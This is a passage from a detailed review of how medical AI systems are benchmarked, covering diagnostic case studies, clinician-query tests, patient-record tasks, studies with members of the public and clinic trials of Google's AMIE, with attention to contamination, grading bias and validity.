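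Most of the lead over the doctors comes from GPT-5 itself, which scored 78.9% with a short, simple prompt. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian account of the study, adds that the panel made little difference to GPT-5's accuracy or costs on the emergency cases. The newer GPT-5.5 got about 85% of the emergency cases right with or without the panel. But on the journal's cases, the panel raised GPT-5.5 from 72% to almost 87%. GPT-5.5 alone did worse than the older GPT-5, which is strange because the newer model is unlikely to know less medicine. The simple prompt probably suited it badly, so part of the panel's benefit may simply be better instructions.

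### Generalists on specialists' cases

A family doctor who suspected something like Erdheim-Chester disease would refer the patient to specialists or a hospital team, but neither study tested specialists or teams. Every report in the collection ends with a diagnosis that somebody eventually reached, so the doctors who treated these patients, with colleagues to ask and days or weeks to think, did far better than 36%.

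Nori and colleagues reply that no single doctor could master such a range of diseases, and ask whether AI systems should be compared with individual physicians or whole teams. The answer depends on where the system would be used. The published comparison with individual physicians is about right for a clinic with one generalist and no specialist within a day's travel. A large teaching hospital would need a comparison with a team, which nobody has run on SDBench.

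The emergency cases partly address the objection, because they are closer to what generalists see and the gap is still 33 points. But emergency doctors also have to triage patients, and they can do that well without knowing the name of the disease.

Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of the patients in the journal's reports is healthy or has a harmless complaint, so they could not measure false alarms. A diagnostician that suspects a rare disease in every patient is not penalized for it on these cases. The emergency set is of limited help because, according to The Express Tribune, it comes from records of admitted patients, and hospitals don't usually admit people with nothing wrong.

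### Memorized reports and estimated prices

To guard against memorization, Nori and colleagues kept the 56 newest cases, from 2024 and 2025, away from the team that developed MAI-DxO. Most of these appeared after the models' training data ended. With o3 and no budget limit, MAI-DxO got 83.9% of the 56 right, slightly more than on the full set. It also solved the Erdheim-Chester case on June 26, 2025, the day the journal published it. Memorization therefore can't explain the 2025 results. The check weakens with each new model, since a case from early 2025 may well be in the training data of a model released in 2026. But GPT-5.5 scored 72% without the panel, which suggests it hadn't memorized the answers.

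If any of the doctors with internet access in the second study found the reports online, 36% is too high.

The prices are rough, since they come from one American health system and leave out the radiologist's time, the patient's travel and the upkeep of the machines. Nori and colleagues point out that every diagnostician faces the same price list, so their costs can still be compared. This is a good answer to the objection that an MRI costs less in Spain, but a weaker one to the objection that a visit has a flat $300 fee, so extra questions add nothing to the bill. MAI-DxO can ask five questions at a time without fatigue, whereas the physicians tested in 2025 asked between six and seven questions per case and ordered slightly more tests than they asked questions. Charging for the doctor's time would have narrowed the cost gap between MAI-DxO and the physicians.

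Another difference in the set-up, however, made MAI-DxO more expensive. It could order up to three tests at once, while the doctors went one step at a time. When Nori and colleagues limited MAI-DxO to one step at a time on the 56 newest cases, its accuracy did not change and its average bill fell from $5,084 to $3,991, since each result could make the next test unnecessary.

SDBench also uses price to represent a test's other burdens, such as risk and delay. A biopsy near the kidney can cause bleeding, and results can take days to arrive. For the woman with the headache, the cheapest way to reach a certain diagnosis might be to wait for the biopsy before treating her. SDBench would record a correct diagnosis at a low price even if she lost her sight while waiting.

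### Beth Israel Deaconess

SDBench doesn't score treatment, and its diagnoses haven't yet affected any patient's outcome. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, beginning with triage in the emergency department. EconoTimes reported in late October that the company had given no start date. As Сизов describes the plan, patients will receive their usual care, and those who consent will also talk to MAI-DxO so that researchers can compare its recommendations with the doctors'. This is a safe way to begin, and because many of the patients will turn out to have nothing serious, researchers should finally be able to measure the rate of false alarms. But since patients' care won't change, the study can't show whether they would do better if doctors followed MAI-DxO's advice.

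## Tests built from clinicians' requests and patient records

SDBench uses cases that puzzled doctors enough for a leading journal to publish them. Other benchmarks take their cases from ordinary clinical work, and the source of those cases largely determines what each benchmark measures.

The woman with the headache could turn up in three such places. Her doctor might type a question into a chatbot:

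> 71F, 3 wks unilateral HA, jaw claudication, ESR 94. start pred today or wait for bx? dose?

This doctor already suspects giant cell arteritis, so the message tests whether a model can name the treatment, but not whether it would have suggested the diagnosis. The patient's hospital record contains the same facts among hundreds of others. The lost vision may be one line in a nurse's note, which a model has to find before it can reason about it. The patient's daughter might instead post on a medical forum, where the model would get an incomplete account in everyday words and then have to answer her follow-up questions.

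### What clinicians ask a chatbot

In April 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free version of its chatbot for verified health professionals in the United States (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*). *HealthBench Professional* (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark that the company released with it. The benchmark covers advice on a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Each of its 525 cases is a conversation between a physician and ChatGPT for Clinicians, and the model under test writes the next reply. Three or more physicians wrote the scoring criteria for each case and settled them over three phases of review. The point system is the same as HealthBench's, except for an adjustment for length.

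In about a third of the cases, the physician was deliberately trying to make the model fail, so the collection isn't a fair sample of what clinicians normally ask.

OpenAI also had physicians answer every request. They were specialists in the right field, with unlimited time and access to the web, which removes most of the handicaps that doctors had in the 2025 comparison. Two public leaderboards, Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional* and *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)*, list the launch scores:

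| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Clinicians (runs on GPT-5.4) | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |

The bare models scored only slightly higher than the physicians. About 11 points of the product's 15-point lead over the physicians come from whatever OpenAI built around GPT-5.4 for clinical use. The company apparently compared that product with its competitors' bare models. By September 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reported a score of 64.7.

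### Cases that were hard for one company's models

The rubrics cover much more than safety and the benchmark favors difficult cases, so a score of 59 doesn't mean that 41% of the advice was bad. OpenAI picked the 525 cases from a pool of 15,079, and those that were difficult for its own recent models appear at about 3.5 times their natural share. Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional* reports that, according to OpenAI, physicians rated 99.6% of the product's responses in pre-launch testing as safe and accurate.

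If 20% of the pool is hard and a model scores 80 on easy cases and 40 on hard ones, it averages 72 over the whole pool. On a test with 3.5 times that share of hard cases, or 70%, the same model averages 52.

OpenAI had a sensible reason for this method, since hard cases delay saturation, but it distorts comparisons between companies. Suppose models A and B each fail on 20 of 100 cases, but not the same 20. If a tester combines A's 20 failures with 20 cases that A handled well, A scores 50%, while B, whose failures are spread evenly across both groups, scores about 80%. A's successor would also score higher than A if it failed equally often but on different cases, so some of the rise in OpenAI's scores since April may not reflect better answers overall.

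This bias works against OpenAI's models and in favor of the physicians, which makes the models' lead over the physicians more impressive. Other features of the test favor OpenAI. GPT-5.4 grades the replies, and the conversations took place in OpenAI's own product, so a rival model presumably sometimes has to continue a conversation that ChatGPT began. As on HealthBench, OpenAI's models also benefit from feedback from the company's physicians. It is impossible to tell which side these biases favor overall.

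*InclusionMed* (2026) reports an independent rerun of HealthBench Professional with 22 models, eight replies per case and the official grader. Among the ten models with the best overall average, GPT-6 Astra led in all six named medical specialties. OpenAI's lead therefore doesn't depend on who runs the test, although it may still depend on the cases and the grader. The project dropped the original HealthBench because it hardly separated eight models of very different strength, whose scores had a standard deviation of no more than 4 points.

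All ten models did worse on planning and carrying out treatment than on assessment and diagnosis. Seven of them scored lowest, among eight kinds of criterion, on gathering information and asking for clarification. So models tend to answer without asking for missing facts, even when the person asking is a clinician who knows which facts matter.

### Working inside a patient's record

*InclusionMed* also reports results on PhysicianBench, which tests a model on 100 cases across 21 specialties in a simulated electronic record system. The model has to look up information, carry out actions and document them. For the woman with the headache, it might have to find the blood result and the note about her eyesight, decide on glucocorticoids, order them at the right dose, request the biopsy and write up the reasons. The model succeeds on a case only if it passes every checkpoint.

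The ten models rank very differently here than on the clinical decision-making cases of HealthBench Professional:

| Model | HealthBench Professional, clinical decision-making | PhysicianBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.6 | 46 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.9 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.5 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57.5 | 62 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 57.5 | 41 |
| Grok 4.7 | 53.5 | 47 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 52.8 | 59 |
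| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 51.2 | 55 |
| Kimi K3 | 48.8 | 33 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 41.9 | 53 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is almost exactly zero. A hospital that chose GPT-6 Astra for its advice might be disappointed by how well it enters orders.

That reading needs some caution because each model tried each PhysicianBench case only once, so a score of 46 has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Choosing the ten models with the best overall average also weakens any correlation between the parts of that average. And the all-or-nothing rule magnifies small differences in checkpoint pass rates. The failure rates imply that Claude Fable 5.1 passed about 91% of the 670 checkpoints and GPT-6 Astra about 87%, yet Fable completed 62 cases and Astra 46. The largest gap between them was in carrying out actions, where Astra failed 19.6% of checkpoints and Fable 10.7%. HealthBench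 Professional doesn't test this because its models only write replies.

Both tests cover only a small part of what hospitals might want from a model. MedHELM, a project led mainly by Stanford researchers, therefore began by sorting 121 tasks, with the help of 29 clinicians, into 22 groups within five broad areas: decision support, note-writing, communication with patients, research, and administration. The team then found or built 35 datasets so that every group had at least one. In their 2025 preprint, nine models did best at writing notes and communicating with patients and worst at administration. An overall average would be of little use to a hospital that only wants help with insurance paperwork, but the hospital can use the groups to find the relevant scores.

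MedHELM scores open-ended answers by averaging the ratings of a jury of three models from different companies. The jury's intraclass correlation with clinicians was 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. Matching the agreement between clinicians is a low standard, and HealthBench's grader also meets it.

BRIDGE tests a narrower skill, reading clinical text. Its 87 tasks come from real clinical sources in nine languages. Its first version, from 2025, compared 52 models and found that open models could match proprietary ones, while medical models built on older systems often did worse than newer general ones. Kim and Yoon found that exam scores hardly predict this skill, so a benchmark for it is useful.

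### General chatbots against tools for doctors

In June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone published a comparison in *Nature Medicine* of three general models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2) and two products for clinicians (UpToDate Expert AI and OpenEvidence). They tested all five systems on cases from three sources. Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* (2026) describes the design and the dispute that followed.

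eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini scored highest on MedQA, at 97.4%, and that all three general models beat OpenEvidence (89.6%) and UpToDate (88.4%). On HealthBench, GPT led with 88.0%, followed by Gemini (79.3%), Claude (77.0%), OpenEvidence (62.6%) and UpToDate (61.3%). OpenAI's own raw HealthBench score for GPT-5.2 is 60.7, so the researchers must have sampled or scored the test differently, and their scores are useful mainly for comparing the systems within the study.

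The third test used 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Twelve physicians rated the answers for correctness, completeness, clarity and safety without knowing which system had written each one, and the general models again did best. Heise online's *Medicine* reports 1,800 ratings in total.

The general models did better as a group on all three tests, but the top model varied, with Gemini leading on MedQA and GPT on HealthBench. The consistent group result is some evidence that the general models' advantage was real in this set-up. The advantage was partly due to UpToDate declining to answer about one in five real questions, as The Medical Republic's *Ouch:LLMs start beating the doctor grade knowledge bots* reports. Declining may be the right response for a reference work when its sources have little on the question, but it would score poorly on completeness.

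The peer reviewers had objected that general models may have seen the public questions and answers in training, so the researchers added the real queries. The full set of queries was not public, which makes leaked answers an unlikely explanation for the third result. The added queries do not address another objection, from the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi, who told Spichak that general models write more fluently and that physicians' overall impressions would favor them for it.

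OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It claimed that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and had published after it refused. Oermann replied that the researchers stood by the study and had disclosed their interests as required.

A second study then reached the opposite result. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, used 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence. In a blinded comparison, 149 physicians, each matched to questions in their own specialty, saw two answers at a time and chose between them. The main measure was the win difference:

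win difference = (wins − losses) / all comparisons

For accuracy, OpenEvidence had a win difference of +24.7%, compared with −1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21.1% for GPT-5.5. Ties were common. In comparisons between OpenEvidence and GPT-5.5, physicians preferred OpenEvidence's accuracy 45.0% of the time and GPT-5.5's 14.7% of the time, and rated the two equal in the rest.

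The source of the questions probably helped OpenEvidence. Its developers have tuned it for its users, and people tend to ask a tool questions it handles well. Feng and colleagues checked this by adding 187 questions from HealthBench. OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy fell to 14.1% on those questions but stayed positive, so the source of the questions may explain part of the result but not all of it.

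Answer length is another possible explanation. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its pairings, and physicians favored every system on accuracy when its answer was the longer one. They took a median of 127 seconds to submit a comparison, which leaves little time to check a claim. OpenEvidence's largest lead, 38.8%, was for the quality of its sources, but the physicians in that group saw only the text of the answers, without citations, so they must have been judging something closer to how well-sourced an answer sounded.

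None of Feng's team works for OpenEvidence, but the company drew the questions, ran the surveys and paid the physicians. Two of the three general models, GPT and Claude, were also newer versions than those in the NYU study. Deciding between the two results would require questions that neither side supplied and specialists who have time to look things up. Model graders would be a poor substitute for the specialists. In Feng and colleagues' data, they generally picked the same winner as the specialists, but a jury of three produced a ranking of the systems that had almost no correlation with the specialists' ranking (−0.07).

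### Follow-up questions from real patients

Of the 388 medical benchmarks that *InclusionMed* surveyed, only 79 involve more than one round of conversation. *THREADMED-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) builds a multi-round benchmark from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified health professionals answer the public's questions. It uses 2,437 threads from 2015 to 2023 in which the patient asked at least two follow-up questions and a professional answered every one.

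Five models worked through 238 of these threads. Each model answered the patient's first question, then received the patient's actual follow-up, and so on. GPT-4o compared each reply with the physician's and scored it 1, 0.5 or 0. The table shows average scores out of 100. For the last column, the models received the physician's earlier replies in place of their own.

| Model | First question | First follow-up | Second follow-up | Second follow-up, with physician's earlier replies |
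|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 51.9 | 47.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 51.8 | 50.2 | 45.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 44.7 | 42.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.5 | 40.1 | 35.7 |

Every model got worse after the first question. One possible cause is the test's design, because the patients wrote their follow-ups to a physician and not to the model. If the daughter's doctor had asked about eyesight and she wrote back "yes, this morning," that reply would make no sense to a model that had asked about dentures. The last column shows a check for this, in which the physician's replies replace the model's, so the conversation is coherent and free of the model's mistakes. Three of the five models still scored even lower. Munnangi and Savage conclude that follow-up questions are simply harder.

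They may be, but the grading could also contribute. The physicians' replies averaged 62 words, and the models' averaged between 227 and 386. After reading several short replies, a model may write a short one and leave out something the grading requires. Nobody has yet checked GPT-4o's verdicts here against physicians' ratings.

The same experiment casts doubt on Munnangi and Savage's view that errors spread through a conversation. They found that GPT-5 gave a wrong reply 38.6% of the time after a wrong one, but only 6.3% of the time after a correct one. Some threads are difficult from start to finish, though, and would produce the same pattern. If earlier mistakes were the main cause, replacing them with a physician's answers should have raised GPT-5's score, but the score fell.

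The rule for choosing threads may also make the emergencies that matter most rare in this collection. If a physician tells the daughter to take her mother to hospital at once and she goes, she probably won't come back with two more questions, so her thread is left out.

### Privacy and leaked answers

A patient's age, town and rare disease can be enough to identify them. To protect patients, Feng and colleagues removed identifying details from the OpenEvidence questions and rewrote the text before release, but a rewritten question may lose the abbreviations, typing errors and odd details that made it realistic. Hospital records are even harder to share. *InclusionMed* found that only 104 of its 388 benchmarks came with enough material for an outsider to rerun them. Access was restricted or conditional for 80, and nothing had been released for 93. UpToDate objected to the NYU study because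 outsiders can't reproduce a result on queries they can't see.

Publishing the cases creates the opposite problem, because they can end up in the training data of later models. The Reddit threads had been online for at least two years when GPT-5 came out. The original posts and first answers seem more likely than the later exchanges to have spread to other websites, so if models have memorized some of the threads, this would exaggerate the drop in performance from the first question to the follow-ups. HealthBench Professional has been open since April 2026, so any model trained since then, including OpenAI's, may have been trained on its cases.

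Developers can also overfit a system to a public test without training on it. By May 2026, Wizwand listed four versions of a system called MDIA on HealthBench Professional, with scores that rose from 52.2 to 62.7. The later versions may well be better, but a developer who keeps whichever change raises the score on the same 525 cases will gain some points that don't carry over to new cases.

Keeping the cases private helps only if their source is private too. *InclusionMed* includes an unpublished diagnostic test of 312 cases adapted from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and a model may have been trained on the original reports. A private set is also no longer entirely private once a tester submits it to a model on a company's servers. Testing models on each hospital's own records, as Alaa and colleagues propose, avoids most of these problems. It works best with models that the hospital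 can run on its own computers, which rules out most of the systems ranked in this section.

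## Tests with members of the public and with patients

Suppose the daughter gets an excellent reply, with advice that a doctor should see her mother today, a question about her mother's eyesight, and a note that many headaches with a sore jaw turn out to be harmless. She remembers the word "harmless" and waits for next week's appointment. Her mother could go blind even though the reply would score highly on HealthBench.

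Whether a chatbot helps depends partly on which facts users supply, how they understand the reply, and whether they act on it. Simulated patients imitate how users supply facts, with varying success, but the other two factors require studies with real people.

### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran the best-known study of this kind, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, which *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026. According to Reuters (2026), they worked with doctors to write ten medical scenarios, from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed in the brain. They recruited 1,298 people in the UK to play patients and decide what might be wrong and what care to seek. Three randomly chosen groups each had one language model to consult (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the control group could use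 whatever they would normally use at home, such as a web search.

In one scenario described by VentureBeat, a 20-year-old student gets a crippling headache on a night out, and it hurts to look down. He drinks regularly, shares an apartment with six friends and has just finished stressful exams, but these details are irrelevant. He has a subarachnoid hemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain, and needs to go to the emergency department immediately.

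heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* gives the main results:

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | 34.5% at most | about 43% |
| People using their usual sources | 47% | about 43% |

People with a chatbot were worse at naming a relevant condition than people without one (34.5% against 47%), and no better at choosing what to do. VentureBeat's statement that the control group was "76% more likely" to name a relevant condition exaggerates the gap, since 47% is about 36% higher than 34.5%. The 76% figure probably compares odds rather than probabilities.

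Models alone identified the condition about 60 percentage points more often than people using them, but chose the right level of care, or disposition, only about 13 points more often. The second gap is small because the models themselves were often wrong about disposition, the decision that matters most for a patient's safety. Even if participants had passed on every fact and followed the advice exactly, they would presumably have chosen the wrong level of care more than 40% of the time.

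### Where the conversations broke down

The Oxford team read the chat logs and found that participants often left out important facts. In VentureBeat's example, someone playing a patient with gallstones mentioned severe stomach pains, vomiting and a link with takeaway food, but not where the pain was or how often it came. Command R+ suggested indigestion, and the participant accepted that.

According to heise, the models named at least one relevant condition in 65% to 73% of cases. That is 22 to 30 percentage points below the original 94.9%, and the share of participants who named a relevant condition in their final answer was at least another 30 points lower. VentureBeat gives the figure for GPT-4o as 65.7%, so at least 47% of the participants whose chats with GPT-4o contained a relevant condition failed to report one.

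The participants may not have received clear advice to follow. A chatbot might list a brain hemorrhage third, after migraine and dehydration, and leave the user to choose. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) attributes the fault to the models, which often raised the right condition but didn't ask for the missing detail or make sure the condition remained part of the final decision. Nathalie Volkheimer, a user experience specialist at the University of North Carolina, told VentureBeat that front-line clinicians learn to ask questions in a particular, repetitive way because patients don't know which facts are relevant and some are embarrassed.

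Medical training seems to help people use a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial of 68 students, in which those with a language model named the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. Students probably know better than laypeople which findings to type in and which suggestions to take seriously. But the cases and tasks differed from those in the Oxford study, so it's unclear how much of the difference in results comes from training.

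Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg told heise that the models' result "alone" is somewhat misleading, because people with expertise probably wrote the queries. Her objection to the 60-point gap is fair, since the gap includes the loss expected when a conversation replaces a complete vignette. The objection doesn't affect the comparison with the control group, whose members started from the same scenarios as the chatbot users.

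### What exam questions and simulated users predicted

The Oxford team also checked whether MedQA scores would have predicted these results. In 26 of 30 comparisons, presumably ten scenarios for each of three models, the model scored higher on MedQA questions than people did when using the model. The size of the gap varied, so user results could not be reliably estimated by subtracting a fixed amount from the MedQA score. According to heise, MedQA scores above 80% sometimes went with user results below 20%.

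In another comparison, a language model took the participants' place. VentureBeat quotes its instructions, which were to assess its symptoms with the chatbot's help, use lay language, keep messages short, and avoid using medical knowledge or inventing symptoms. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, at least 26 percentage points above the rate for real users.

Most medical benchmarks with simulated patients also don't test what the patient concludes from the chat. Oxford's simulated users had to state their conclusions, but in CRAFT-MD or MedRoundsQA the patient only answers questions, and the grader scores the model's diagnosis. Such a benchmark can detect that a patient withheld a fact, but not that a patient heard the right diagnosis and forgot it.

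Simulated users have the same weakness outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who worked through 165 tasks from a customer-service benchmark. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote in too uniform a style and showed little real frustration, so AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulators also rated the agents more favorably than people did.

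### Acting, and models from 2024

It is hard to say whether real patients would do better or worse than the participants in the Oxford study, who were acting out written scenarios. The participants had no pain to distract them, but also no fear to make them read carefully and no symptoms beyond those on the page. The scenarios also supplied facts that a real user may not have. A daughter asking about her mother, for example, can't report lost vision if her mother never mentioned it.

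All three models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with current ones. A repeat would also need to account for the AI-written summaries that Google now puts above search results, which the control group might see.

Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) offer some indirect evidence on newer models in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*. In July 2026 they tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with four scripted patients. Each patient began with a vague, harmless-sounding or misspelled message and revealed the danger later. In 9 of the 12 combinations of patient and model, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions.

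One patient was vomiting and suspected food poisoning. He had diabetes and had skipped his insulin, so he might have had ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication. None of the three models asked about chronic illness or regular medicines in its first reply. In a separate example, ChatGPT asked about medical conditions, but only after lengthy advice about fluids, bland food and warning signs. A rubric criterion for asking that question would give full credit wherever it appeared, but a sick person may stop reading before reaching it.

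A short instruction to ask first and advise later reduced the count from 9 in 12 to zero. Even then, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines at the start. The patients were scripted and each combination ran only once, so these results show that newer models can still behave in a way that hurt Oxford's users, but they don't show how often people would come to harm.

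### AMIE and the actors

Google has tested the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), a chatbot that takes a patient's history and suggests possible diagnoses, first with simulated patients, then with actors and finally in a clinic. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024) explains that transcripts of real visits made limited training material because they are full of slang, sarcasm, interruptions and ungrammatical sentences. AMIE therefore also practiced on simulated patients. Each round of practice included four conversations on each of 613 common conditions and two on each of 4,617 less common ones, or 11,686 in total.

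The developers then ran practical exams in the OSCE format, with trained actors as patients. AMIE's diagnostic reasoning was comparable to that of primary care physicians and in some respects better, according to the summary in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026). A later study, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 scenarios that each ran over several visits. Google reports that AMIE matched the physicians in overall management reasoning, and that its plans were significantly more precise and closer to guidelines.

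Using actors as patients allows a fair comparison between doctor and chatbot, because both can face the same patient, the correct diagnosis is known in advance, and specialists can judge the results without knowing which of the two produced them. Researchers can also include a heart attack without endangering anyone. But actors stick to the case they have learned, whereas two patients in the clinic study wanted help with something other than the complaint in their booking. One wanted to talk about pregnancy and the other about mental health, both of which the study excluded.

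### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Brodeur and colleagues ran the clinic study between April and November 2025 at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the Boston hospital where Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO. The patients had booked a prompt primary care appointment for a new complaint. Up to five days before the visit, they chatted with AMIE by text. It asked questions, summarized the case so that they could correct it, and suggested diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor then received the transcript and a summary.

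A physician watched each chat live through a shared screen and had to stop it if someone was in danger of harming themselves or others, if the chat caused serious distress, if it could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked. No physician stopped a chat. One hundred patients finished the chat, and 98 went on to see the doctor.

The March 2026 preprint mentions three occasions on which the supervising physicians stepped in to add or correct something. One physician asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. *The Lancet* published the study that October (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*). Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026)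 reports that physicians corrected or added to up to six chats.

Zero stops in 98 chats is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a fairly high rate of danger. If 3% of such chats needed stopping, the chance of seeing none in 98 would be:

0.97⁹⁸ ≈ 5%

Clinic staff had also already redirected anyone who needed emergency care, so the study couldn't show whether AMIE would recognize an emergency, which exams with patient actors can test. Participants had to be existing patients who spoke English as their primary language and had a computer to type on. They were younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients.

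AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 of the 98 cases and ranked it first in 55. Three internists determined the final diagnosis from medical records eight weeks after the visit, without seeing AMIE's output. But many of the doctors who wrote those records had seen AMIE's suggestions, and in 52 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis. Doctors who had read the transcript said it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57% of visits. AMIE may therefore have influenced the answers it was scored against. It did somewhat better in the 52 cases without a confirming test, perhaps because of this influence or because those complaints were simpler. Its accuracy was still high in the other 46.

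The comparison between AMIE and the doctors has a similar problem, because the doctors had more information. They could examine the patient and read the medical record, and many also had AMIE's notes. Evaluators who didn't know the source of each plan found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness, but rated the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective.

In *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026), doctors found the transcript helpful in 33 of the 44 visits for which they had read it and returned a survey. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether those visits went better than usual. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam acknowledge this limitation, and also that the study was confined to a single center and a text-only chat. Google's parent company paid for the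 study.

AMIE's set-up avoided both problems in the Oxford conversations. AMIE asked for facts instead of waiting for patients to offer them, and a doctor read its suggestions, so the patient didn't have to pick out the right one. That may be why the visits went smoothly, but testing this would require a control group. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes the next step, a randomized study with the US healthcare provider Included Health.

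### What patients and doctors did afterwards

Researchers have rarely observed whether people act on a chatbot's advice. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that experiments and surveys on self-triage mostly recorded what people intended to do.

An exception is *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment covering more than 10,000 visits at a large public hospital in China. The researchers randomly offered some patients a chatbot before their appointments and compared them with other patients of the same doctors. The offer reduced the share of patients who received any prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share who had diagnostic tests by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it, so the estimated effects on users were much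 larger, a 27-point fall in prescriptions and a 16-point rise in tests.

The chat logs offer a possible explanation, because the chatbot attached warnings to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservations 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to companies' fear of liability, but it could equally be sound advice in a hospital that prescribes too many antibiotics. Total spending didn't change, and the team found no sign of worse health in the short term but could not establish whether patients were better off. Patients with access to the chatbot also reported lower satisfaction and less intention to follow the doctor's advice, although these survey estimates are imprecise.

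A rubric might reward each of those warnings separately without showing that, together, they would change what doctors prescribe. The chatbot's role matters too. Basu's *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions* comments on a randomized trial of a chatbot that prepared patients for specialist visits. According to Chen and colleagues, the chatbot took histories and suggested diagnoses and tests on the clinic's behalf, which shortened consultations, and patients were more satisfied.

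*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of instructing the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, among 802 American adults who wanted to prepare for a doctor's visit. Some used a basic chatbot with minimal instructions, and the others used a structured one that gathered context, explained what to expect and helped them list their questions. Of those who used the structured chatbot, 73.8% felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those who used the basic one. Clinicians judged the preparation comprehensive in 67.2% of the structured conversations they reviewed and 50.6% of the basic ones. A benchmark score for Gemini 2.5 Flash would not show this difference, because both groups used the same model.

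Clinicians' ratings of the replies did not correlate significantly with patients' ratings of how ready they felt, which is a problem for any benchmark that relies on physicians' criteria to judge what helps a patient. Google's team randomized 5,960 people, but most never had a usable conversation. The control group also had a chatbot, so the results don't show that either version is better than a list of questions on paper.

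### Checking a benchmark against people

To validate a benchmark, researchers could randomly assign people to eight or ten models with widely different scores. Participants would work through the benchmark's own cases, and the researchers would record what each person decided, not what the model said. If models with higher scores led to better decisions, the benchmark would have some criterion validity. A second round with new models and new cases would test whether the match was a coincidence.

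The Oxford study compared three models, which is too few to show whether a benchmark ranks models correctly. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so a worthless benchmark has a one-in-six chance of getting the order right. Comparing scenarios as well gives more data but tests something different, since a benchmark might predict that everyone struggles with gallstones without showing which chatbot handles them best.

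Simulated users need to be checked on how many of the relevant facts they mention, how often the model then names the right condition, and how often that condition reaches the final answer. The Oxford team's collection of 1,800 conversations, called HELP-Med, is useful for this, and *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) draws on it. *SimulatorArena* (2025) presents 909 conversations gathered to test simulators in mathematics tutoring and document writing. Such records can show whether a simulator writes like a person, but replaying them can't test a new chatbot, because the person was answering an older one.

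Some benchmark results yield predictions that researchers could test with real people. For example, Mohamed and colleagues found an education gap with simulated patients. Researchers could give the same cases to people with different levels of schooling and see whether the gap appears there too.

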